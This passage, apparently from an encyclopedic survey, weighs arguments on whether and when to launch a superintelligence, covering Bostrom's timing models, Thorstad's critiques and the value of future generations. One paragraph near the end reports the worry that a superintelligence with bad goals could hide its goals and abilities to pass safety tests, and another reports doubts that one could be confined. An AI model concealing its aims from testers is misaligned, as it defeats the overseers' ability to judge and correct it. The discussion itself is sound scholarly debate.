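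A better answer is that if people may choose death, as Yudkowsky proposed, the risk of boredom after a thousand years is no reason to deny someone the first two hundred. He gave a similar answer to people who say that pain is necessary for growth. He wrote that some kinds of maturity do require terrible experiences, but that this is a flaw in human minds that people could correct.

Others fear that only the rich would benefit. Yudkowsky replied that a friendly superintelligence would not care how many "green pieces of paper" a person owned. He imagined it offering each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an upload with an equal share of the solar system. Uploads could copy themselves into poverty within seconds, so anyone who wanted to create a new person might first have to give that person enough computing power to live on. Bostrom thought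 the exact division mattered less than making sure that everyone got a significant share, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would support a very long and very good life. Both replies assume that the machine already cares about everyone, so they do not reassure people who expect a company or a government to write its goals.

The money might also do more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky did not answer this objection directly, but supporters could use a calculation he made. He compared a traffic-control AI responsible for a few million lives with a superintelligence that could affect billions. On strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second should count as much as the certainty of the first. He offered this as a rough guide to which scenarios designers should prepare for, and said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, who would decide everything by adding up the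 benefits.

The arithmetic becomes extreme when applied to donations. Suppose a million dollars spent on clinics saves 200 lives. The same million spent on Friendly AI would save more lives on average if it raised the chance of saving six billion people by more than one in 30 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, or be sure that the money doesn't lower the chance instead. Supporters of almost any cause that might save everyone could make the same claim. This weakens the argument from leverage, because the number of lives at stake can't make up for a lack of evidence about what the money does.

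Yudkowsky did not think that putting six billion lives above everything else excused deceiving the public or risking strangers' lives. He wrote that the end does not justify the means because the end so often fails to materialise or proves worthless to the people it was supposed to help, and because humans, with the emotions evolution gave them, should not trust themselves without safeguards. He used this argument against people who would suppress a technology they thought dangerous, but it applies equally to builders who would launch a superintelligence over other people's objections, since they are human too. Globalism requires the builders to be willing to share everyone's fate, but their willingness does not mean that everyone has consented.

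### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) shared the hope of a transformed future but questioned whether preserving humanity should be its main purpose. He began with happiness, but saw that maximizing it might produce a universe of endless pleasure without thought. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But people are much less happy than a mind could be, and a machine that pursued only joy and growth might replace them with something better. He therefore added choice, so that people could decide their own future even if they chose to be unhappy or to stagnate. He called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

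This scheme weighs choice against joy and growth, so no one has an absolute right to it. Suppose a machine could turn the Earth into computers for happier minds, against the wishes of the people living there, and that doing so scores +30 for joy, +30 for growth and −50 for choice. With equal weights, the total is +10 and the machine goes ahead. If choice counts double, the total is −40 and it leaves people alone. These numbers are arbitrary, but Goertzel gave no weights, and humanity's survival could depend on them. Yudkowsky's Sysop would never let anyone be killed without their permission, so it would not do this calculation.

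Goertzel also considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He liked this less because everyone might then choose to play video games alone forever.

Goertzel also had a technical objection to Friendly AI. By 2004 Yudkowsky was describing its aim as "humaneness", the qualities such as compassion that people wish they had more of. Goertzel suspected that such a complicated set of human attitudes would not survive a machine's repeated rewriting of itself, and that a short, abstract principle had a better chance. He wanted to test this on simple self-modifying programs. Bostrom's argument that a machine protects its top goal applies equally to complicated and simple goals, but it rules out only deliberate changes, so a complicated goal might still be easier to damage by accident. The drawback of an abstract principle such as "joy" is that a machine could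 preserve it through every rewrite even if no humans were left to feel it.

Goertzel saw two main ways forward. The first, "AI Buddha", was a self-improving machine built on joy, growth and choice. The second, "AI Big Brother", was much like his AI Nanny and would keep the world roughly as it is by watching everyone. He preferred the first, though he thought it riskier. He proposed fast but careful research on AI below human level, to learn how such systems change when they rewrite themselves. He then wanted a public effort to explain the findings before anyone decided between the two.

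Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could carry on with life on Earth as it is. Those who wanted a transformation could falsely promise this, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion, and was optimistic because people have come to accept nearly every technology they first distrusted. But they usually did so after seeing it work for someone else, which would not be possible with a change to the whole world.

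## The case from future generations

The 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky wanted to stop are few compared with the number of people who might one day live. On the impersonal view, these possible people count too. Given the chance of extinction, their number is a reason for patience in building superintelligence, though it would otherwise seem an overwhelming reason to build it quickly.

### What a second of delay costs

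*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people an advanced civilisation could support with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. It puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at 10¹³ (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

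That figure assumes that a computer can run a conscious mind. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gave a lower estimate that assumes ten billion ordinary human beings living around each star, which still puts the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

On these figures, someone who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. A friendly superintelligence might bring it forward by centuries, so utilitarians seem obliged to hurry. Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", refers to the value lost through delay, but later writers often use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, as the reference entry *astronomical waste* points out.

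### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner. Faster progress could realistically bring settlement forward by only years or decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last, while extinction would lose the whole future.

Suppose the good future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. Starting a year late loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, which is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years". It can be much higher, because delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival is 50%, raising it to 51% is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

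By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by one in a billion, and a mistake if it lowers the chance by that much. The argument therefore favours delay only when it improves safety.

The argument also depends on caring about distant years as much as near ones. For someone who values each year 1% less than the year before, a year's delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies only a year or two of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, as Bostrom notes, because it makes a person's life matter less merely for coming later.

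Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned the argument into a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people could live on the planet for another billion years, there would be room for 10¹⁶ lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average.

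### Why never building it might also be a loss

Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as a type of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means close to the highest possible economic productivity and control over nature. A world government that blocked new technology forever could cause this. People might live contentedly until the sun made Earth uninhabitable, and still miss nearly everything they could have had. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives of a century each, compared with 10¹⁶ lives on Earth.

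A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily have this effect. In a footnote, Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could easily and quickly develop the most advanced technologies, even if it chooses not to. People who reached maturity by other means and then declined to build superintelligence would not have stagnated. To show that a permanent ban would forfeit the future, its opponents need the further premise that humanity can't reach maturity, or can't survive for long, without superintelligence.

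Bostrom's view of the present supports the second half of that premise. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for years or drift in space for far longer, but it can't hover for long because it will run out of fuel. He thinks humanity has technologies that could destroy it, without the wisdom or cooperation to control them. If he is right, people should eventually build a Friendly AI, but only once further delay would no longer lower the total risk.

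### Two risks to trade off

Background risk accumulates as long as humanity remains vulnerable to threats such as nuclear war or engineered disease. Transition risk is the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence that turns out to be unfriendly. Each year of waiting adds background risk, but it also lowers transition risk if safety research is making progress.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal model of this trade-off by Binder (2021). Let *δ* be the background risk per year and *p*(*t*) the chance that a machine launched at time *t* is friendly. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then launch safely, so its chance of success is

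*W*(*t*) = *e*^(−*δt*) × *p*(*t*).

This keeps rising as long as the proportional growth rate of *p* is more than *δ* a year. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. After one year, the transition risk is 18%, and the chance of success has risen from 80% to about 81.9%. Waiting keeps raising the chance of success until the transition risk is down to about 1%, which takes 29 years and gives a 96% chance of success. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best time to launch is after eight years, when the transition risk is about 9% and the chance of success is only 84%.

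If safety research stalls, the model implies that people should launch the machine at once, however dangerous it is, because waiting brings no benefit and a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone. This follows only if nothing else, such as disarmament or better vaccines, can reduce the background risk.

The same calculation shows why a government might launch too early. A government that fears losing a war might face a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction, while humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1%. That government would accept a 9% transition risk, when everyone else would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Publishing a safety technique that cuts the transition risk from 15% to 8% could therefore make the world less safe, because the risk would then be low enough for that government to launch.

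Nobody knows how large the background risk is. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. In an informal 2008 poll, mostly of academics who study global catastrophes, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%. That figure covers every cause of extinction, including AI, so using it as the risk of waiting for safer AI would count the danger from AI twice. Bostrom says in his 2026 paper that the background risk looks set to increase as other powerful technologies appear, which would favour an earlier launch.

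In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom judged the background risk from other dangers to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. It is probably not a runaway AI, which would spread through space and be visible, so other dangers would be worse than they look. But the hard step may have been the origin of life, which is behind us, and an AI could kill its makers without leaving their planet. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore weak evidence for hurrying to build superintelligence.

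### Does anyone lose by never being born?

A couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, because the child they might have had does not exist. On the person-affecting view, failing to create Bostrom's 10³⁸ possible people also wrongs nobody, so the speed of development can matter much more.

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that favours the impersonal view. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the second war would end human history. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only these deaths count, the difference between the two wars is about a hundredth of the difference between peace and the first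 war.

The person-affecting view also has trouble with future people who will certainly exist. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so different policies produce different people. Suppose the present generation uses up the Earth's resources and leaves the people of 2300 with lives barely worth living. If it had been thriftier, those particular people would never have been born, so the policy did not make them worse off. Anyone who still thinks the policy was wrong cares how well future lives go, regardless of who lives them.

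A person can care about that and still see no reason to create more people. This middle position is a serious problem for *Astronomical Waste*, whose arithmetic depends on the number of lives mattering as well as their quality. Bostrom's 2013 paper offers reasons to protect humanity's survival that don't depend on how many people will live. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Another is a duty to hand on what earlier generations left. These are good reasons not to risk extinction, but they don't establish how much delay a given reduction in that risk would justify, and they don't require anyone to fill the galaxy.

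### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Suppose people had to make a final choice between permanently banning superintelligence and launching it. The ban would guarantee humanity a billion years on Earth, with 10¹⁶ lives. The launch would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to 10³² lives and would otherwise kill everyone. The launch has an expected value of 10²⁰ lives, ten thousand times as many as the ban, so anyone who simply maximises expected lives would have to choose it, even though it would almost certainly cause extinction.

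Philosophers call this willingness to risk everything on a tiny chance of a huge reward "fanaticism". Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that very small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

One answer is that the chances are not small. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. This answer works for the choice humanity faces as a whole. Launching a superintelligence now rather than in twenty years could change the odds of survival by several percentage points, and people take chances of that size seriously in ordinary life. The answer doesn't defend the similar argument for donating to Friendly AI, because one gift is very unlikely to make the difference even if humanity's prospects are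 good.

### Would later centuries be safer?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the utilitarian assumptions but disputes the arithmetic. If each century of human existence is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. When *r* is 20%, this is only 4*v*, the value of four centuries.

Suppose people remove this century's risk completely. They gain one safe century and then face the same dangers as before, so the gain is exactly *v*, whatever the level of risk. That is a great deal of good, but not an astronomical amount. A project that removes only a trillionth of the risk may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

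For humanity to have even a 1% chance of surviving the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, the average risk of extinction per century could be no more than about one in two million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that use the risk over the whole future instead of the risk in each period, since reducing the total risk by one percentage point is far harder than reducing the risk in a single period by the same amount.

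Many people who think the present risk is high reply that it will soon fall. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) associates with Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord. Thorstad agrees that it could rescue the argument if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table gives his estimates, in centuries of human existence, of the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

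| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, death is almost certain, and the money would do more good making the remaining days pleasant.

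Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety too weak. Trends such as closer international cooperation may make humanity wiser, but they are far too modest to cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology. Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

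*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that matters most to the case for Friendly AI, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Thorstad says this argument raises too many questions to answer in a single paper.

His criticism has little effect on when to launch, because background risk and transition risk threaten the same future, so the value of that future does not appear in Binder's condition. But the criticism matters a great deal to whether people should launch at all. By Thorstad's formula, a world that faces a 20% risk every century is worth 4*v*. If a friendly superintelligence would cut that risk to 1%, the future after a successful launch is worth 99*v*, and launching is better than never launching as long as the transition risk is below 96%. If it would cut the risk only to 15%, the transition risk must be below 29%. If it would leave the risk at 20% and make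 life no better, no transition risk is worth taking.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a large fall in risk. A superintelligence could foresee dangers and help plan against them. Once a civilisation has reached technological maturity, it has fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and no disaster on a single planet could destroy a civilisation with many colonies.

Most of these benefits require more than a machine with good goals. Rival governments that each have a superintelligence could still go to war, so they would need a lasting agreement. A single government or machine strong enough to prevent every disaster could also make a bad political order permanent, and Bostrom counts such repressive control as an existential risk. The danger may also continue after the launch. People survived the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945, but they have lived with the risk of nuclear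 war ever since. If superintelligence adds to the background risk in the same way, people have reason to wait longer than Binder's model recommends.

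## The case from people alive today

On the impersonal view, a delay does little harm as long as the background risk of extinction stays low. But people who die during the delay miss whatever a friendly superintelligence would have done for them, and if the delay is long enough, that includes everyone now alive. This loss is central to Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. He takes the person-affecting view and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, leaving aside matters he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status.

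Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which writers who fear AI often use, because people who refuse to play roulette stay safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

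Comparing the launch of a superintelligence to surgery works better for one sick person than for a whole species. A patient who dies in surgery leaves other people alive, but a failed launch would kill the healthy along with the sick and prevent any future generations. On the person-affecting view, the deaths count against the launch, but the loss of future generations does not.

### Launch now or never

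Bostrom's simplest model offers only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. He estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death where it is for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, at about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

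(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The general version uses yearly death rates. Let *m*₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, so that the two life expectancies are 1/*m*₀ and 1/*m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives a quality-adjusted life expectancy of *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching gives (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

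*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves incurable, and the figure falls from 97% to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, but 33% is still well above the one-in-ten risk that some people think would justify an indefinite ban.

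In the model, failure means immediate death and scores zero. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with bad goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of bad goals, perhaps 100%. But failure could also be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the machine kept people alive in misery. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to 88%. If half of all failures did, it would fall to 65%.

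The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. The other nine would gain nothing, so no risk would be worth taking for them.

### How long to wait

People can usually postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available, and Bostrom's main model allows the launch of superintelligence to be delayed in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces *p* at a continuous rate *k*. If *p* falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105.

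Consider a short further delay of *h* years. The risk falls by *kph*, and since a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years of life, this gains *kph*/*m*₁ years per person. Everyone also gets *h* more years of ordinary life before the launch. But a fraction *m*₀*h* of people die while they wait, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *p* at 1/*m*₁ years. The gains and losses balance when

*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁,

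and solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If the risk is already below *p*\*, they should launch immediately. Otherwise, starting from a risk of *p*₀, they should wait (1/*k*) ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years. Bostrom gets the same answer in an appendix by writing the expected years of life for a launch at time *t* as

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*kt*))/*m*₁

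and finding where this is highest. The first term is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect after it.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the threshold is 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, as in Bostrom's table of results. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk below 0.3%, but 71% of people would die first and the average would drop to about 430.

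| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. When research is fast, people should hold out for a low risk, but they soon get there. When it is slow, each year of waiting buys so little safety that it isn't worth the deaths, so they should accept a high risk now. The longest waits come in between, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. (One entry in Bostrom's table looks like a copying error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his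 formula gives about 31.)

If success would already extend life greatly, extending it further has little effect on the threshold. In the worked case, a million years of life instead of 1,400 would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if success added just 20 years, the threshold would be about 6% and the wait about 20 years.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5% a year to give a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of eight billion. The current rate is lower because most people now alive will die several decades from now. At a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold in the worked case is about 6% and the wait about 20 years. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years.

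The model has nearly the same form as Binder's (2021) in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If we ignore *m*₁, which is tiny, Bostrom's threshold is *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *k*). Binder's is *δ*/(*δ* + *k*), where *δ* is the yearly background risk of extinction. Replacing a 2.5% risk of personal death with a 0.1% risk of extinction lowers the threshold from 19% to 0.9% and lengthens the wait from nine years to 38. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more. Bostrom's calculation gives equal weight to everyone alive, but it reaches the same answer as a selfish calculation by someone with average prospects.

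### Impatience and a better life

Many people value a benefit less the later it comes, even if they are certain to live to enjoy it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success would then multiply the value of people's remaining lives by less than 2, rather than by 35. Assuming safety research makes no progress, discounting would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

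Bostrom adds the discount rate to the denominator of *p*\*, which lowers the threshold and lengthens the wait. The effect is large when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while people who discount at 3% should wait 29 years. The utilitarian objection to discounting has less force here because people are discounting later parts of their own lives.

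Superintelligence might also make life better, which can reverse the effect of impatience. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Life after success is equally good | Life after success is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

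Impatient people have little reason to risk their lives on launching superintelligence if it would only make life longer, because most of the benefit would be centuries away. But if life would also be much better, the benefit would start on the day of the launch, so they would want to launch soon.

However good that life would be, some risks would still be too high to justify launching. With a 3% discount rate, the risk threshold in this case never rises above 34%, so people should still wait more than three years even for an infinitely good life. If life after the launch would be better, people lose more by dying before it, but they also lose more if the launch goes wrong.

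### Are a thousand years worth 25 times as much as forty?

The calculations so far value every year of life equally, apart from differences in quality and date. But few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x*^(1 − *γ*). He sets *γ* at 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the formula implies that people would refuse the coin toss.

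In the simplest model, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. In the worked case, with a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after success, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. These changes are small, but *γ* comes from choices about ordinary human lifespans. Nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, and the value people place on extra years may decline much faster over centuries than over decades.

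Some people think that a human life is complete at about seventy and that more years would add little. If they are right, the best date to launch superintelligence is considerably later, since the young would be risking the years that matter most for years that matter less. Bostrom replies that they are confusing age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it is no evidence that the thousandth year would be worth as much as the fortieth.

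In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who wants to maximise well-being and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose a year of life at today's income scores 5 points. If every doubling of income adds 0.7 points, ten doublings bring the score to 12, and a one-off extinction risk of up to 58% would be worth taking. If the first doubling adds 0.5 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the score can't rise above 6 however much income grows, and the highest acceptable risk is 17%.

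Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lengthens their lives than if it only makes them richer. In the example with the limit of 6 points, doubling everyone's lifespan would raise the highest acceptable risk from 17% back to 58%. Jones's model also differs from Bostrom's in its timing. Jones has a planner decide when to stop the AI, because the danger mounts for as long as it runs, whereas Bostrom has people decide when to start it, because the danger comes at launch and shrinks while they wait.

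### A pause once the machine exists

Safety research is unlikely to progress steadily. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have one, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

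In one of his scenarios, the machine already exists and launching it now would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. Research cuts the remaining risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. Assuming a 3% discount rate, diminishing value and a life twice as good after success, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate of reduction drops to 5% a year. By then the risk is 26%.

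If the machine is instead five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year in the meantime, the best pause is again 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is 20%. But if people could have the machine now, the better choice in Bostrom's model would be to skip the five-year wait and launch after a 1.3-year pause, even though the risk would be 26%. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the machine should be built quickly but launched only after a pause.

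Counting only deaths, this looks like a bad trade. At today's rate, about 310 million people would die in the five years saved, while an extra six percentage points of risk to eight billion people means about 470 million deaths on average. The trade looks good in the model because the assumed death rate is three times today's and because impatient people want the better life sooner.

A pause before launch also depends on people being able to study the machine safely during it. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence confined. If they were right, the danger may begin when the machine is finished, and the months set aside for safety research would come too late. Pausing before the machine reaches full strength would avoid some of this danger, but researchers would learn less.

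Other dangers could grow during the pause. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, or push rival countries towards war. Bostrom finds that if the machine already exists and its starting risk is 80%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. A treatment for ageing discovered by other means would justify a longer wait.

Up to this point, Bostrom assumes that people know how dangerous the machine is. In a further model, people start out considering seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the machine fails a test equals its current risk. For a simpler example, suppose a machine is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk, an average of 42.5%. If it passes one test, the average falls to 18%, and if it fails,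 the average rises to 76%.

Testing lets people launch early after good results and late after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario where the machine already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research progresses faster in later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, but people are better off overall.

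These gains depend on dangerous machines failing tests more often than safe ones do. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence with bad goals might realise what its makers were looking for and hide its goals and abilities. The most dangerous machines would then pass, and people would learn little from a good result. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are also useless if the people in charge intend to launch whatever the results are.

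### Who should want it sooner

Many people have far more or fewer years left than the average of 40. If launching now carries a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait about 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable, so they too should want an earlier launch.

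Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that they should favour an earlier launch than his other models imply, since the sick and the old are among the worst off and may not live until a launch is safer. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average.

Bostrom suggests comparing how long people's whole lives will be, in reply to the objection that old people have already had their share of life. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. In rich countries, people of about 80 are worst off by the whole-life measure, because younger people will benefit from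 decades of further medical progress. This gives extra weight to people who want an early launch.

The argument from the worst off depends on whether they would share in the benefits, and Bostrom leaves out how countries would divide those benefits. A poor farmer with ten years to live has good reason to want an early launch if a resulting cure would reach the farmer's village, but if only the rich would get it, the farmer would bear the risk and gain nothing.

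Bostrom also worries that the people who choose the date may never be the ones who need superintelligence soon. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait several decades, and by then another fairly young and healthy group may have replaced them. His own rule would not cause endless delay if safety kept improving, because the risk would eventually fall to the threshold.

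### Ninety-seven deaths for three long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One reader, debating the paper with him online, pointed out that a launch that kills most people could then count as an improvement in life expectancy. If it were certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, two more than people have now. Yet almost everyone would think it monstrous to kill 97 people so that three could live for centuries.

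The reader then argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain, because in the second case about 240 million people survive and can have children, while extinction rules out any future generations. Anyone who cares even slightly about future people should therefore prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, so if the certain deaths are unacceptable, the gamble is too.

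Bostrom replied that 97% was only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable. He went on to more complicated models because the simple one ignores how benefits are distributed and how the value of extra years declines. He added that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are identical. Although a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand, it leaves some people dead and others with centuries of life, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

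His reply removes the most shocking number, but the refined models still allow large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the rule recommends launching when it reaches 32%. The reader could ask the same question about killing 32% of humanity to give the rest long lives. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also weaker when someone deliberately launches a machine knowing it has about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

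### What people care about besides their own lives

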